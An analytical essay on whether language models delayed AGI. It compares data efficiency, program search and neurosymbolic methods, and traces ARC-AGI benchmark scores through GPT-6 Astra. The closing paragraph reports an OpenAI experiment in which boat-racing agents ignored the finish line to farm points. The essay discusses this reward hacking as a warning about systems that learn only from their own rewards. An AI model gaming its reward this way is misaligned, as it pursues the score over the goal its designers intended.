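The comparison is similar for language. Researchers who train small models on a child-sized amount of language usually limit it to about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. Microsoft AI pretrained its reasoning model on 30 trillion tokens, about 300,000 times as many.

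Neither ratio is a clean measure of learning ability. A teenager has already spent 16 years watching things move, with a brain that evolution prepared for it. Waymo's total is the distance its cars have driven, not the minimum they needed to learn to drive. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggested to the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world. Neural networks are better than people at predicting how proteins fold, for example.

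Methods that avoid language models also still need more data than people do. A person who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero played about 240 times that many. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data, but it had first trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. The companies developing these methods hope the methods will eventually learn from less data, but so far they have mainly shown that the methods can learn from different data.

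### Searching for programs

Chollet argues that a language model retrieves and blends stored patterns, while a new problem calls for a new program. He proposes searching for that program, but the number of candidates makes this difficult. With 100 basic operations and a solution that takes five of them in a row, there are 10 billion programs to try. If a neural network can narrow each step to five likely operations, only 3,125 remain. Chollet therefore wants to combine a network's intuition about where to look with the exactness of search.

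Program search had early success on François Chollet's ARC puzzles. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, when GPT-3 solved none. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the worked examples. This scored about 43%, compared with about 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. Search greatly improved the score, but this method still relied on a pretrained language model to write the programs.

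In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It evolves small programs that compress the examples, and it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second edition of the benchmark. It used 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the 2026 leaderboard.

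That is a good result for the money. Public puzzles are a weaker test than hidden ones, though, because a designer can look at them while choosing which operations to include. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They argue that combining symbolic and neural methods works better than using either alone.

Marcus has argued for decades for combining neural networks with symbolic systems, and in January 2024 DeepMind published a strong example. AlphaGeometry paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with a symbolic engine that deduced what followed. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Such hybrids had lost their advantage by July 2025, when a general Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while reasoning in ordinary language.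 DeepMind's formal systems had reached silver a year earlier.

In July 2025, Marcus argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because language models now write and run code, which makes them partly symbolic. That is a fair description of how people use these models. But laboratories built these systems by giving a scaled-up language model a code interpreter, and most of the money still went into the model.

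Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026. Cao argues that more data can make a language model's coverage denser but will always leave gaps. The company's system tries to fill those gaps by manipulating an explicit, changing structure of concepts. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system produced a design for a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. A reporter and an editor at the publication Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and thought the result looked similar. Scientists had been publishing on butterfly-wing lattices for decades, so the demonstration could not show that the system had gone beyond its training data.

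### The tests that were meant to resist scaling

Chollet designed ARC in 2019 so that storing more patterns would not help much. One of the public puzzles gives several pairs of grids. This is the first pair, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black.

```
Input            Output
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
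. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

Other pairs include green shapes with gaps, which stay as they are. The rule is to colour a black cell yellow if green cells completely enclose it, even if some of those green cells touch each other only at the corners. The solver must apply this rule to a larger grid. Most people see the rule in seconds because they already know what an enclosed space is. Memorising other puzzles helps a program little, because the next puzzle has a different rule.

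The table gives scores for three editions of ARC-AGI. The first two use static puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the aim.

| Date | System | Edition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | About 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 1 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 172 times the compute | 1 | 87.5% |
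| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 1 | About 10% |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 1 | 53% |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 2 | Under 3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2 | 54% |
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | 3 | Under 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own memory features | 3 | 99.9% |

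Up to 2024, ARC-AGI scores supported Chollet's view that bigger models gain skill but not intelligence. When the o3 preview passed 75%, he called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and said a larger GPT-4 could not have done the same. But he said it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. OpenAI's researchers described it more simply as a language model trained with more reinforcement learning than o1.

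It is fairly clear that reinforcement learning and longer answers contributed far more to that first jump than better prediction did. GPT-4o, o1 and the released o3 have nearly the same prediction losses, but they scored about 5%, 30% and 53%. GPT-4.5, despite its extra pretraining, scored only about 10%. Repeated sampling also helped, as the o3 preview gained 12 points when it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six. OpenAI had also trained the preview on most of the public practice puzzles, which may account for some of its lead over the released version.

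Scores on the second edition rose within a year, and Chollet's team became warier. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on that year's competition, credits much of the progress to refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it and improves it. One entrant built this way had only 7 million parameters. The report also concludes that leading models' reasoning is still limited by the knowledge covered in their training, and it describes new kinds of contamination. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used ARC's own numbering of colours although the prompt did not mention it.

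*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the game levels. It was published by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, which had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. The sample-efficiency gap had closed, at least for learning a small game on the spot, but only after the model had trained on vastly more data than any person sees.

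The foundation called Astra a step change and a move towards generalisation, but not AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed mechanics, unlike the real world. Chollet reviewed the announcement before publication.

The two Astra scores differ because of memory. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own features also preserve its hidden reasoning between turns. With them, Astra scored 96.7% even when set to use no reasoning effort, so it did not need to reason at length before each move.

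Still, the way Astra played had something in common with the approaches that Chollet and Marcus favour. It wrote the rules of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand it had invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another set-up, where it could run code, it built maze solvers and planners for particular games. This is program search, and it uses symbols. But no engineer supplied the symbols, and Astra, which did the searching, is a descendant of GPT-3.

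Nobody outside OpenAI can divide the credit for this last jump between size, reinforcement learning and search. OpenAI attributes the model to years of work across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Its base models were improving quickly again by then, unlike in the years of o1 and o3. OpenAI has not published a score for the base model alone, or for an older base model given Astra's later training, and either would help a lot. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on games like these, since ARC Prize makes some of them public.

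### Did language models set the field back?

Most of the evidence that has emerged since 2024 counts against Chollet's estimate that year that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years. In January 2025 he went further, saying that someone who truly understood intelligence could develop AGI with a million dollars in training costs, as The Decoder (2025) reports. Toby Pohlen, who had left DeepMind to help found xAI, replied that DeepMind once believed massive scale was unnecessary and that the evidence had repeatedly contradicted that belief.

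ARC is the closest thing to a fair contest between the two views. Chollet designed the test to favour his approach, entering cost little, and prizes went to people who did well with little compute. The small systems did surprisingly well for their cost, but they scored far below large language models trained with reinforcement learning, which reached the highest scores on all three editions.

Alternatives to language models have also had earlier chances to succeed. DeepMind spent most of the 2010s on reinforcement learning, with Google's money, and produced systems that played games at a superhuman level. Researchers worked on symbolic AI for several decades. Neither approach had today's chips, as a defender of Chollet could point out, but demand for language models is a large part of why those chips exist. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, the architecture that most language models use.

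A better argument for Chollet's side is that the field has neglected the right idea before. Frank Rosenblatt built a learning network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. By 1971 most researchers had turned to hand-written rules, and neural networks did not prevail until about 2012. Their poor results in between were weak evidence about their potential. The same could be true of JEPA or of learning from experience now, and a billion dollars in 2026 does not restore the attention from researchers lost since 2020 or reverse the end of open publication, which Chollet also blamed on OpenAI.

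The claim that language models have delayed AGI by five to ten years is hard to test because it compares the actual history with one that nobody can observe, and it needs a date for AGI in both. If language models were to reach AGI in 2030, the claim would mean that another route could have got there between 2020 and 2025, and nothing the rival approaches have shown makes that plausible. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2050, the estimate will look much more reasonable. Progress along the way is also hard to compare, because there is no common measure for a robot that places a cup 80% of the time and a model that solves olympiad problems.

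When Chollet says "set back", he also assumes that reaching general intelligence earlier would have been better, which Marblestone doubts. He told Transformer that models trained on human writing pick up values close to ordinary human ones, whereas a system that learns purely from its own rewards may end up pursuing almost any goal. In one early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game ignored the finish line and circled to collect points. Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" if general intelligence would have turned out that way on the other route.
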